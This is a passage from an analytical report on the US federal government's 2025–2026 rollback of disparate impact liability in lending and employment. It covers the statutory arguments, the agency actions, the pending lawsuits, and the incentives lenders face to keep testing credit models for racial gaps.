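The Office presents its requirements as applying these limits, but at least one goes much further. The Office would accept as a "business necessity" any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. It cites an 1819 Supreme Court decision that read "necessary" in the Constitution about as loosely, but this standard would leave employers little to prove. The National Women's Law Center objects that the Office's reading contradicts Title VII. Morenoff (2026), who runs the American Civil Rights Project and opposes disparate impact, calls the Office's constitutional analysis "admirable" but argues that it fails to reconcile Title VII's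 text with keeping any disparate impact liability.

The Office's best recent support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that act to prohibit discriminatory results, and courts had applied the amendment broadly for decades. The Supreme Court held that the amendment creates liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way, but it has not yet done so.

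Another reply to Scalia is that knowing about a gap differs from deciding individual cases by race. New Haven took promotions away from people who had already taken an exam. The majority in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender choosing between two credit models before using either is in a similar position. Whichever model it picks will score every applicant by the same formula, and no applicant has yet earned a result under the other one.

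The Office rejects this distinction if the purpose of the choice is to alter racial balance. Its legal support for this is weaker than its confidence suggests. The passage it quotes from *Callais* concerns decisions in which race influenced "a government actor", and the Office adds decisions made "at the behest of" one. It also cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions to a selective Virginia high school. Starr (2024), in *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness*, identified the next stage of the legal battle as whether courts will strike down race-neutral policies because of their aims.

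The constitutional objection is strong against a lender that lowers its standards until approvals reach a racial target, but weaker against one that drops a requirement because it did not predict default. Both lenders looked at race, but the second lender's reason for the change would hold for applicants of any race. The objection is also weaker for age than for race, since courts are more tolerant of distinctions by age, and the Office left disparate impact claims about age discrimination at work out of its opinion.

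### The wording of ECOA

The Office's argument about ECOA does not depend on the Constitution. Under *Inclusive Communities*, an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel compared ECOA with provisions the Supreme Court had already interpreted:

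| Provision | Key wording | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a) (sales and rentals) | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a) (home loans and similar transactions) | "discriminate against any person in making available such a transaction" | Yes |
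| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(1) (hiring) | "fail or refuse to hire" because of age | No, according to a plurality of justices |
| ECOA (credit) | "discriminate against any applicant" | Undecided |

ECOA has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect". It also bars discrimination "on the basis of" race, and the Office argues that a lender cannot ordinarily discriminate on the basis of something it did not know about. Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who supports disparate impact claims under ECOA, conceded in 2018 that the textual analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them.

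Section 805(a) is a difficulty for the Office because the Court read it as covering disparate impact, even though its wording is much like ECOA's. The Office explains that the Court carried over the meaning of section 804(a), and that ECOA has no neighbouring provision that could supply such a meaning. This is plausible, because the Court said very little about section 805(a). But it also implies that wording like ECOA's can cover unintended disparities in the right statutory context.

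Defenders of the effects test rely on the 1976 committee reports, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives. The Office dismisses the reports as hindsight, because the words "discriminate against" date from 1974 and the 1976 Congress only added protected groups. But race was one of those groups, so the reports came from the Congress that first banned racial discrimination under ECOA. They are reasonable evidence of what its members thought the ban would do. The Office's better answer is that Congress voted on the statute and not on the reports.

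In May 2026 housing advocates and two fair lending consultancies sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, and that federal agencies accepted the effects test from 1977 until the new rule. The plaintiffs also argue that "on the basis of" refers to effects because the Supreme Court used the phrase that way in *Griggs*. This argument is weak because the phrase in *Griggs* is the Court's own, while Title VII uses "because of". The failed bills are also only modest evidence, since a bill can fail for many reasons.

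Court decisions help the advocates less under ECOA than they did in housing, where the appeals courts had agreed before Congress amended the law. When Congress amended ECOA in 2010, several appeals courts had assumed that the effects test applied, but none had squarely decided the question, so Congress had no settled reading to endorse.

In February 2018, the Office had informally advised the CFPB that ECOA could reasonably be read to include disparate impact. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the Office now asks which reading is best. That change is a fair reason to revisit the question, but the earlier advice suggests that the text is less clear than the Office claimed in its 2026 opinion.

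Under the Supreme Court's current approach to statutes, the Office probably has the better argument about ECOA. Judges may soon decide the question. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of community developers filed a second suit in October. The textual argument concerns only what Congress enacted, so someone can accept it and still want Congress to add the missing phrase.

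### Does everything have a disparate impact?

In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), Heriot argues that disparate impact law is so broad that it gives the EEOC extraordinary discretion. She has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that has mattered in a real case and has no disparate impact on any protected group, and she has never had to pay. A strength requirement, for example, favours men, who are stronger than women on average, and a requirement to have worked in a doughnut shop favours Cambodian Americans, who are more likely than others to have done so.

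An agency that could accuse almost anyone has discretion over whom to pursue, and Somin argues in *Disparate Impact As a Non-Delegation Violation and Major Question* that officials have used it ideologically. In 2012 the EEOC issued lengthy guidance warning employers about criminal background checks, which exclude more Black applicants. It issued no such guidance on employers' COVID-19 vaccine mandates, although Black workers were less likely to be vaccinated. She concludes that Congress has in effect given agencies its lawmaking power, which the Constitution forbids.

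Defenders of disparate impact usually reply that the tests of causation and business necessity protect most companies. Hart observes in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that disparate impact claims very rarely succeed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law condemns almost everything.

Somin answers that these safeguards protect employers less in practice than they appear to. Lawyers disagree about whether business necessity covers any practice related to the job or only those the employer can show are crucial to its survival, so cautious employers assume the stricter standard applies. The EEOC investigated G4S, which supplies armed security guards, over its background checks, although few employers have a better reason to ask about criminal records. Somin adds that the four-fifths rule helps little because employers often learn a requirement's effect only after using it.

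Both sides may be right, because Hart is describing court judgments and Somin is describing the pressure on companies to settle or abandon a test. Companies that do so never appear among the unsuccessful claims. Clearer standards would relieve much of this pressure. An agency could publish how large a gap will lead to an investigation and what evidence will justify a practice. Somin acknowledges that her constitutional argument doesn't affect private lawsuits, because it concerns only the power of agencies.

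The objection is most persuasive where the usual safeguards are missing. Between 2022 and 2024 the FTC alleged in several cases, mostly against car dealers, that charging some racial groups more on average was an "unfair" practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general consumer protection law. It called this "unfair discrimination", a term insurance regulators use for price differences not justified by risk. The FTC renounced the theory in its 2026 statement. Section 5 lists no protected groups and includes no test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The earlier commissioners had also treated the price gap itself as the unfair practice, which left dealers with no underlying policy to defend.

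No court ruled on the FTC's theory. In August 2024 the commission included it in a complaint against a dealer that had agreed to settle. The next day it left the theory out of a very similar complaint against a dealer that wanted to fight. Andrew Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner and now the chairman, inferred that the majority was afraid to let a judge examine it. His criticism is convincing, but in the same statement he rejected disparate impact under ECOA, where lenders did have a recognised defence.

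### Where does the gap come from?

The FTC's statement also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote that defenders of disparate impact "doggedly assume" that an institution produced the gaps found within it. The objection is that a lender did not create the differences in family wealth, schooling and employment that affect credit scores, so if it uses the scores in the same way for everyone, it is only recording existing inequality.

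This objection uses "cause" differently from how the law does. In the invented example of two credit-score bands, history may have caused the difference in scores, but the lender's decision to rely on scores turned it into a difference in loans. The effects test concerns that decision, and a lender can pass without proving that it had no part in the history.

Most of the gap in mortgage approvals appears to come from outside the lender, which affects how much a lender could do about it. The 2025 study by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, which traced most of the gap in denials to observable risk, also examined recommendations from automated underwriting systems that do not consider race. These systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who had lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their homes' value. This is evidence against widespread unequal treatment by loan officers,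 but it does not show that the systems use the best available measures of risk.

Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A reliable borrower with a thin file can therefore look much like an unreliable one. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. The lender did not create the thin files, but it may be able to add other information, such as a record of rent payments.

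Interest rates allow a cleaner test. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, the buyer takes on the risk of default and charges for it using a fixed grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender therefore pays the same for credit risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared borrowers within cells and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates. They estimated that these gaps, together with similar ones on federally insured mortgages, cost Black and Hispanic borrowers more than $450 million a year. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were about as large at online lenders that relied on algorithms as at other lenders.

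Differences in default risk cannot easily explain this result, but differences in the loans might. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called "discount points", for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied federally insured loans and found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and that lenders offered all groups the same trade-off between the two. Anyone comparing only rates would have mistaken a different choice of loan for a worse price. The study's data do not cover loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so its results do not challenge all of the earlier finding.

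Together, these studies support Thomas's warning against assuming that a gap began with the lender, but they also show why a regulator would want to check.

### A model without intent

The FTC claims that disparate impact liability is unnecessary because the law against intentional discrimination is enough. It argues that courts have long experience of detecting false excuses, so a company cannot escape liability by hiding its motive behind a neutral rule. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral characteristic, such as a postcode, because it expects it to correlate with race. The CFPB's new rule also covers proxies, but only when a lender designs or applies them intending to favour or disfavour a group.

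Machine learning can produce a proxy that nobody intended. Suppose that in a car lender's old records, 8% of Black borrowers and 4% of white borrowers defaulted, and that the whole difference arose because dealers had charged Black borrowers illegal markups that made their payments harder to meet. The lender has since ended markups, so 4% of each group would now default. It trains a model on the old records, leaving out race but including hundreds of other facts, such as whether the applicant shops at a certain chain of stores.

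Half of all applicants are Black and half shop at the chain. Black people make up 80% of the chain's customers and 20% of everyone else. Shopping there has no effect on default, but the old records suggest otherwise:

- Chain customers: (0.8 × 8%) + (0.2 × 4%) = 7.2%
- Everyone else: (0.2 × 8%) + (0.8 × 4%) = 4.8%

If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 6%, it will refuse all the chain's customers. It will then approve 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25, although every applicant has the same true risk.

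A court looking for intent would find none. The programmers did not choose the store because of race, and the software selected it because it predicted defaults in the data. Even a lender that discovered the problem but kept the model because replacing it would be expensive would have a good defence. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it.

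The effects test would cover this case. An examiner could identify the shopping variable as the source of the gap and show that the lender could remove it without losing accuracy on new loans. Real cases are harder because a variable that tracks race usually also helps predict default. The lender could then justify keeping it, and the outcome would depend on whether a better alternative existed.

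Disparate impact can also help expose motives. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and its allies argue that it can "smoke out" disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice. The Office of Legal Counsel uses the same phrase to describe the only use of disparate impact it still accepts. But a model like the car lender's has no hidden motive to expose, so the claim that intent-based law is sufficient is wrong for such systems, which increasingly make these decisions.

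### Measuring, liability and remedies

People who object to disparate impact may object to measuring gaps, to imposing liability for them, or to what companies do in response. The federal documents often don't distinguish between these objections, although each would justify a different reversal.

Complaints about cost and errors in BISG are objections to measuring. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a business group's declaration that one regulator's adoption of disparate impact could raise a company's compliance costs by more than $1 million a year. The Office also complains in its Title VII opinion that employers often have to study the effects of a practice by race just to find out whether the Guidelines apply. Someone persuaded by these points would remove the duty to test, or reduce the data that companies must collect. But a government that stops collecting the data also loses statistics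 that could reveal intentional discrimination, and the Office accepts such statistics as evidence in both of its opinions.

The textual and breadth arguments concern liability, as does the FTC's complaint that a disparate impact claim labels a company racist without evidence of motive. A legislature could address that complaint by stating that a finding of disparate impact does not imply bad intent, or it could abolish the liability and keep the records.

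Scalia's argument is mainly about remedies. Under a narrow version, a lender could not set racial targets or apply different cut-offs to different groups, but it could choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. The Office's broader version would rule out that choice too if the lender made it to change the racial balance. A lender that accepted the broader version would have good reason to stop testing its models for racial gaps, even if such testing remained legal, because a record of a gap could later be used as evidence of why it changed the model.

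## What did the federal government undo in 2025 and 2026, and what still stands?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025, and the CFPB published its rule ending the effects test on April 22, 2026. Other agencies changed instructions, regulations, legal opinions and settlements, some before the CFPB acted and some after. Congress changed none of the statutes. How much a later government could restore, and how fast, depends mostly on which instrument each agency used.

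### The executive order

The order set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It deprioritised enforcement, revoked earlier presidential approvals of disparate impact, and instructed the attorney general to repeal or amend regulations based on it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also required a review of pending investigations and lawsuits. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney general had to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

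An executive order takes effect when the president signs it, and a later president can revoke it the same way. It cannot amend a statute or a regulation, so lenders had the same legal duties on April 24 as on April 22. The order did change how the government handled its own cases. In 2024 the FTC had accused Asbury Automotive, a group of car dealers that refused to settle, of violating ECOA. In July 2025 the FTC dropped the discrimination charge, although ECOA and Regulation B had not changed since it filed the case. The commissioners said they lacked evidence of intentional discrimination and could have continued only on a disparate impact theory, contrary to the order.

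### Examination manuals

Bank supervisors could also act quickly, because an agency can change its instructions to examiners without public comment. On July 14, 2025, 82 days after the order, the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook and told examiners to stop looking for it. Examiners may no longer request or review a bank's own disparate impact analysis, or reach conclusions about its disparate impact risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC removes reference to disparate impact for examiners* (2025). So an examiner who saw a bank's own study showing a large racial gap could not use it to make a finding of disparate impact.

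That summer, the National Law Review noted that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had not yet made similar changes. The FDIC later changed its manual too.

In the earlier example of a bank that makes no home loans below $60,000, an OCC examiner may no longer test that rule for disparate impact or ask the bank to justify it. But if loan officers waive the minimum for white applicants and enforce it against Black applicants, the examiner can still treat that as discrimination.

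A later comptroller could reissue the old handbook about as quickly as this one withdrew it.

### Rules for recipients of federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as schools and transit systems. For decades, federal agencies' regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices that unintentionally produced disparities. The Justice Department removed that prohibition from its own regulations on December 10, 2025, about seven and a half months after the order.

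Other departments followed. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its version, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its own in July, and HUD (2026) proposed to do the same in August. HUD's proposal would delete "or effect" from a rule against discrimination in choosing sites for federally funded housing, leaving only a ban on discriminatory purpose. It would also stop requiring funding recipients to take "affirmative action" to overcome the effects of past discrimination.

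These repeals matter more than they would under most civil rights laws because a 2001 decision, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, ended private disparate impact suits under Title VI. Suppose a transit agency uses software to choose which bus routes to cut, and the cuts fall mainly on Black neighbourhoods. After *Sandoval*, the residents could not sue under Title VI without evidence of intent, but they could complain to the Transportation Department, which could enforce its regulation. With the regulation gone, they cannot use Title VI to challenge the unintended disparity.

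A later administration could reissue the regulations, but it would face a legal difficulty. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court assumed the regulations were valid but noted a "considerable tension" between them and its reading of Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. HUD now relies on that passage, and so would anyone who sued to block the reissued regulations.

### Regulation B

The effects test was part of Regulation B, which is binding, so the CFPB could not change it just by instructing its staff. The bureau published a proposed rule on November 13, 2025 and allowed 32 days for comments. NCLC reports that the bureau received more than 60,000 comments and left the proposal substantially unchanged. The bureau issued the final rule 160 days after the proposal, and it took effect 90 days later, on July 21, 2026.

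The old regulation stated that "the Congress intended an 'effects test' concept" to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The new one states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Because the CFPB adopted the opposite position, a lender can now cite the regulation in its own defence. For its housing rule, HUD has instead proposed deleting the old language and leaving the question to judges.

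CFPB examiners can no longer treat a card company's failure to search for a less discriminatory model as a violation. If they suspect that a variable is a deliberate stand-in for race, they need evidence of why the company chose it.

The same rule narrowed an older ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban used to cover "acts or practices" as well as statements, so it could apply to a lender that avoided opening branches or advertising in Black neighbourhoods. It now covers only statements, including images. A statement breaks the ban only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of race or another protected characteristic. NCLC, which opposes the rule, expects more lenders to aim their best offers at selected groups online as a result, and the new commentary does specify that encouraging one group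 to apply does not count as discouraging others.

Much of Regulation B survived. Lenders must still keep their application records and tell rejected applicants why they were refused. The restrictions on asking applicants about race also remain. Most of the data needed to measure a gap between groups is therefore still kept, although the CFPB removed the legal standard for judging one.

### Legal opinions and the FTC

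On February 2, 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked for the Justice Department's opinion on employment law, and the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) delivered it on June 9. Within weeks, the opinion affected federal hiring rules too. On July 31 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets those rules, removed references to the 1978 Guidelines from its regulations, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* explains. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, but those regulations no longer cite the Guidelines as a way to prove that a procedure is job-related.

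The opinion on ECOA came seven weeks after the CFPB's rule, so it changed little at the bureau at first. It may matter more later, because a new CFPB director who wanted to revive the effects test would face a Justice Department opinion against it. A new attorney general could have the opinion withdrawn, and the office's lawyers can reach different views, since the office informally advised in 2018 that ECOA could reasonably include disparate impact.

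The FTC's policy statement followed on August 7, 2026. Besides ending disparate impact cases, the commission said it would bring no discrimination claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even for intentional discrimination. The FTC says it will still enforce ECOA, which dealers violate if they deliberately charge Black borrowers more for car loans. But ECOA covers only credit. If a dealer deliberately charged Black customers more for cars bought with cash, the commission would not use Section 5 against it, and the customers would have to rely on other civil rights laws.

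The statement does not bind the FTC or anyone else, so a later majority of commissioners could vote to abandon it. Winning cases afterwards would be harder, because the only court to consider a theory like the commission's earlier one rejected it in 2023, in a case against the CFPB.

The FTC also modified three past settlements. An agency can relax the terms a company agreed to, either with the company's consent or by asking a court to change them, and the company has little reason to object to being released from an obligation. Settlements can still survive the reversal of a related policy, as the Ally settlement did after Congress voted against the CFPB's car lending bulletin in 2018.

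### Repeals that agencies have not finished

HUD's disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act is still in force. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove the three-step test it adopted in 2013 and leave the standard to the courts. Comments were due February 13, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The proposal was still pending when HUD published its Title VI proposal in August. HUD reopened the comment period for 60 days, but only for comments on the Title VI changes, and appears not to have issued a final rule since.

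The 1978 hiring Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are closer to repeal. The EEOC split the repeal into two parts, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The interpretive part of the Guidelines tells employers how to measure adverse impact and justify a test. The EEOC planned to withdraw it in November 2026, effective January 2027, and had not opened it to public comment. Repealing the duty to keep records for such an analysis requires a separate proposal and a comment period. Law360 reported that the repeal of the interpretive part had reached the White House for review by October 20, but the EEOC appears not to have published it yet.

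Withdrawing the Guidelines could leave some employers worse off. The Guidelines protected employers that validated their tests by an approved method, and without that protection, rejected applicants could still sue under Title VII. Judges might continue to use the old methods because they reflect decades of research on testing, or they might accept something looser. The National Law Review article advises employers to keep their validation records until that becomes clear, which is sensible, since an employer that threw them away could lose its best defence.

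### What still stands

Title VII and the Fair Housing Act still cover disparate impact, since agencies cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Inclusive Communities* by deleting a regulation. ECOA's text is also unchanged, although its meaning is disputed.

Private suits are the main way to enforce these laws while federal agencies decline to. Under the Fair Housing Act, borrowers can challenge unintended disparities in mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and can win damages and lawyers' fees. NCLC, which writes guides for consumer lawyers, advises that such a claim over a credit card or car loan is now much harder, because a court would have to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The 1866 civil rights statutes that protect contracts and property require proof of intent.

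Private lawsuits only partly replace bank examinations. An examiner can inspect a lender's whole portfolio before anyone complains, but a rejected applicant usually knows about only one decision. To bring a disparate impact claim, the applicant has to suspect a pattern, find a lawyer, and persuade a judge that the evidence is strong enough to demand the lender's data.

A later administration may still have time to challenge lending decisions from this period. ECOA generally allows five years to sue, the Fair Housing Act allows two for private suits, and Title VII gives workers 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state. If a lender used a credit model with a large racial gap to reject an applicant on June 1, 2026, someone could sue under ECOA until June 2031, more than two years after the next president takes office in January 2029.

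Two other provisions weaken this threat. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for only 25 months, so the lender in this example could discard the file in July 2028. ECOA also protects a lender that conforms in good faith to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably argue that this protection covers decisions made under the new Regulation B since July 21, 2026. Their argument is plausible, but courts may disagree about whether a lender "conforms" to a rule that merely stops prohibiting something.

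State law also remains. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, although many may not cover unintended disparities. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

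### How *Loper Bright* limits both sides

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A new administration could therefore adopt a different reasonable reading and expect judges to accept that one too.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view but do not have to accept it.

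HUD cites *Loper Bright* as a reason to repeal its Title VI regulations, arguing that an agency cannot extend a statute beyond its "single, best meaning". The same principle limits the CFPB, which says ECOA has no effects test. A judge who thinks the statute covers unintended disparities can reject the bureau's new regulation.

*Loper Bright* also gives defenders of the effects test a modest advantage. The Court wrote that an agency's interpretation deserves particular respect if the agency adopted it near the time Congress passed the law and then held to it consistently. The Federal Reserve's 1977 reading of ECOA meets both conditions, while the CFPB's new one meets neither. But respect is weaker than deference, and a judge who finds ECOA's wording clear may give this history little weight.

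The decision would also constrain a future administration. A new CFPB director might want to restore the effects test in 2029. If no appeals court has ruled by then, the bureau can write a new rule, but lenders will sue and a judge will decide what ECOA means without deferring to the bureau. If the Supreme Court has held that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, the director will probably need Congress to amend the statute. If the Court has held that ECOA also covers effects, borrowers can bring effects claims regardless of the CFPB's regulation, and a director who opposes those claims could only decline to help the borrowers.

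If the ruling is unfavourable, the director might still be able to keep a limited effects test under ECOA, which authorises the bureau to write rules that prevent evasion of the statute. The director could argue that the test catches hidden intentional discrimination. HUD has already rejected this kind of argument for Title VI, reasoning that its regulations covered far more conduct than a precaution against hidden intent could justify. A narrower rule might do better, but it would not restore the test that applied to lenders before 2026.

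### The lawsuits over the CFPB's rule

Two lawsuits could decide which of these situations a future director inherits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. The companies sell fair lending analysis and software and expect the new rule to reduce demand, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

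Besides their arguments about ECOA's text and history, the plaintiffs object to how the bureau made the rule. According to NCLC's summary of the complaint, they say that the comment period was too short, that the analysis of costs and benefits was inadequate, and that the bureau failed to convene a panel of small businesses. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also claim the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director got the job.

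The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. That choice may hurt them if the good-faith defence protects what lenders do in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial and that their written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Howell has therefore not yet ruled on whether the rule is lawful.

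The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer reports that they challenge the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouraging applicants and the new limits on special purpose credit programmes. By early December, the court does not appear to have ruled. Because Massachusetts and Washington are in different appeals circuits, the two cases could lead to conflicting rulings on what ECOA means.

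A court's reasoning will matter as much as who wins. If a judge strikes down the rule because the CFPB skipped a required step, the old regulation will probably return, but the bureau could complete the step and issue the same rule again. A ruling that ECOA itself covers disparate impact would be much harder to reverse.

The plaintiffs also risk a Supreme Court ruling that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact liability. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in the first case to appeal and thinks the dispute will probably reach the Court, where the conservative majority may well rule that way. A later CFPB director could repeal the 2026 rule but could not overturn the Court's decision. Waiting for a friendlier administration would not have avoided this risk, because lenders could challenge that administration's rule too.

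### Time to undo and restore each part

Restoration can be slow even when the new administration wants it. HUD took more than two years to restore its housing rule under President Biden (HUD, 2023). The table gives the time each reversal took, or has taken so far, and what would undo it.

| Instrument | Time to undo the earlier position | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential policy | One signature, April 23, 2025 | An order from a later president |
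| OCC examination handbook | 82 days after the order | New instructions from a later comptroller |
| Justice Department's Title VI regulations | About seven and a half months after the order | A new regulation that survives a challenge based on *Sandoval* |
| Effects test in Regulation B | 160 days from proposal to final rule, then 90 days until it took effect | A court decision against the 2026 rule, a new rule that courts accept, or an amendment to ECOA |
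| Justice Department's position on Title VII | About four months from the EEOC's request to the opinion | A new opinion; courts can already disagree |
| FTC enforcement policy | About 15 months after the order | A vote by a later commission, then court decisions accepting its claims |
| HUD's Fair Housing Act rule | Unfinished almost 11 months after the proposal | Nothing yet; after a repeal, a new rule, with private suits continuing in the meantime |
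| EEOC's hiring Guidelines | Unfinished; the EEOC planned for repeal to take effect in January 2027 | New guidelines from a later commission; the test in Title VII remains |

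## Does testing continue when the federal mandate is withdrawn?

Lenders seldom publish their fair lending tests, and OCC examiners stopped asking national banks for disparate impact analyses in July 2025, so outsiders must rely largely on predictions and legal advice. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted in April 2026 that many lenders would keep their compliance programmes. Jesse Van Tol, who heads an advocacy group for community lending, told the publication that he expected "good actors" to carry on as before. BLDS and SolasAI, the two companies suing over the CFPB's rule, predict that lenders will buy less testing. Their forecast is not neutral, because they have to show that the rule harms them in order to sue. Law firms' forecasts aren't neutral either, because they sell compliance advice.

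### Why a lender might keep testing

Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026), a law firm's note written before the CFPB finished its rule, advised lenders to keep testing. One of its reasons was that the law had not yet changed, but it did change for credit cards and car loans in July. Other reasons still apply. State regulators and attorneys general enforce their own disparate impact laws, borrowers can sue, and a later administration could challenge current lending decisions within ECOA's five-year limit.

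The last of these matters less for decisions made since July 21, 2026, because ECOA's good-faith defence may protect them. Private suits threaten mainly mortgage lenders, because of the Fair Housing Act.

Baker Donelson also says testing is good business because it can reveal requirements that keep out qualified applicants. It can do this when a model uses a variable that does not predict default, but an ordinary accuracy check might find the same variable without any data on race. Comparing groups is most useful commercially when a model's errors mainly affect one group, which can happen when many people in that group have little credit history.

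### Why a lender might stop

Cost is the simplest reason to stop testing. Suppose a year of testing costs a small lender $100,000, and its only concern is a $2.5 million payment like the one Massachusetts obtained from a student lender in 2025. Testing would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of such a payment by at least four percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the lender also worried about private suits, legal fees and bad publicity. A lender that operated only in states with little enforcement might never recover the cost.

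The results can also hurt the lender in court. A study that identifies a gap and the variable behind it supplies much of what a plaintiff would have to prove. If the study also finds a less discriminatory model that performs equally well, keeping the old model becomes hard to defend under an effects test. But switching because of the gap carries the opposite risk under the Office of Legal Counsel's broader view of remedies.

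| What the lender does | Risk under an effects test | Risk under the Office's broader view, if applied to credit |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | Liability if the model has an unjustified impact | Low |
| Tests, finds a gap and a better alternative, but keeps the model | High, because its own study shows what it refused | Low |
| Tests and switches models because of the gap | Low | High, because its records show why it switched |

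A lender that faces an effects test has to weigh the risk of an undiscovered violation against the risk of documenting one.

### The privilege for self-tests

Congress addressed part of this problem in 1996 by adding a privilege to ECOA for lenders that test their own compliance. Where the privilege applies, neither applicants nor government agencies can obtain the test results or use them in a case alleging an ECOA violation. The Fair Housing Act has a similar provision.

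Regulation B defines a self-test narrowly. The lender must design it specifically to check compliance with ECOA, and it must create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. In the classic example, a bank hires people of different races to pose as borrowers and compares how its staff treat them. If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the bank must also take corrective action to keep the privilege.

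A disparate impact test of a credit model usually falls outside this definition because it analyzes the lender's existing applications, typically with BISG estimates of race. Under Regulation B's official commentary, a statistical analysis of existing files is not a self-test.

A lender might get closer by running invented applications that differ only in surname or postcode through the model, and arguing that the scores are new information. But such a test mainly shows whether the model treats otherwise identical people differently. To measure disparate impact, the lender also needs to know how the model scores its real applicants, whose incomes and credit histories differ.

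Regulation B generally bans lenders from asking applicants their race, but it also lets them ask for a self-test if they explain that answering is optional. The answers would be new information, but the lender would compare them with approvals and denials, which would still be ordinary loan records.

The CFPB's 2026 rule makes the privilege even less useful. If ECOA has no effects test, a study of disparate impact arguably no longer checks compliance with ECOA. The privilege also does not clearly protect a lender in a case a state brings only under its own law. Lenders can have their lawyers commission the analysis and claim attorney–client privilege instead, but that protects legal advice better than it protects the underlying facts. A lender that wants to show a regulator its good results may also have to give up some secrecy.

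### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

Massachusetts has treated a failure to test as a fault in itself. On July 10, 2025, eleven weeks after the executive order, its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Her office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents the case as one about AI underwriting. But the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes a refinancing model whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, based on what they expected to predict default.

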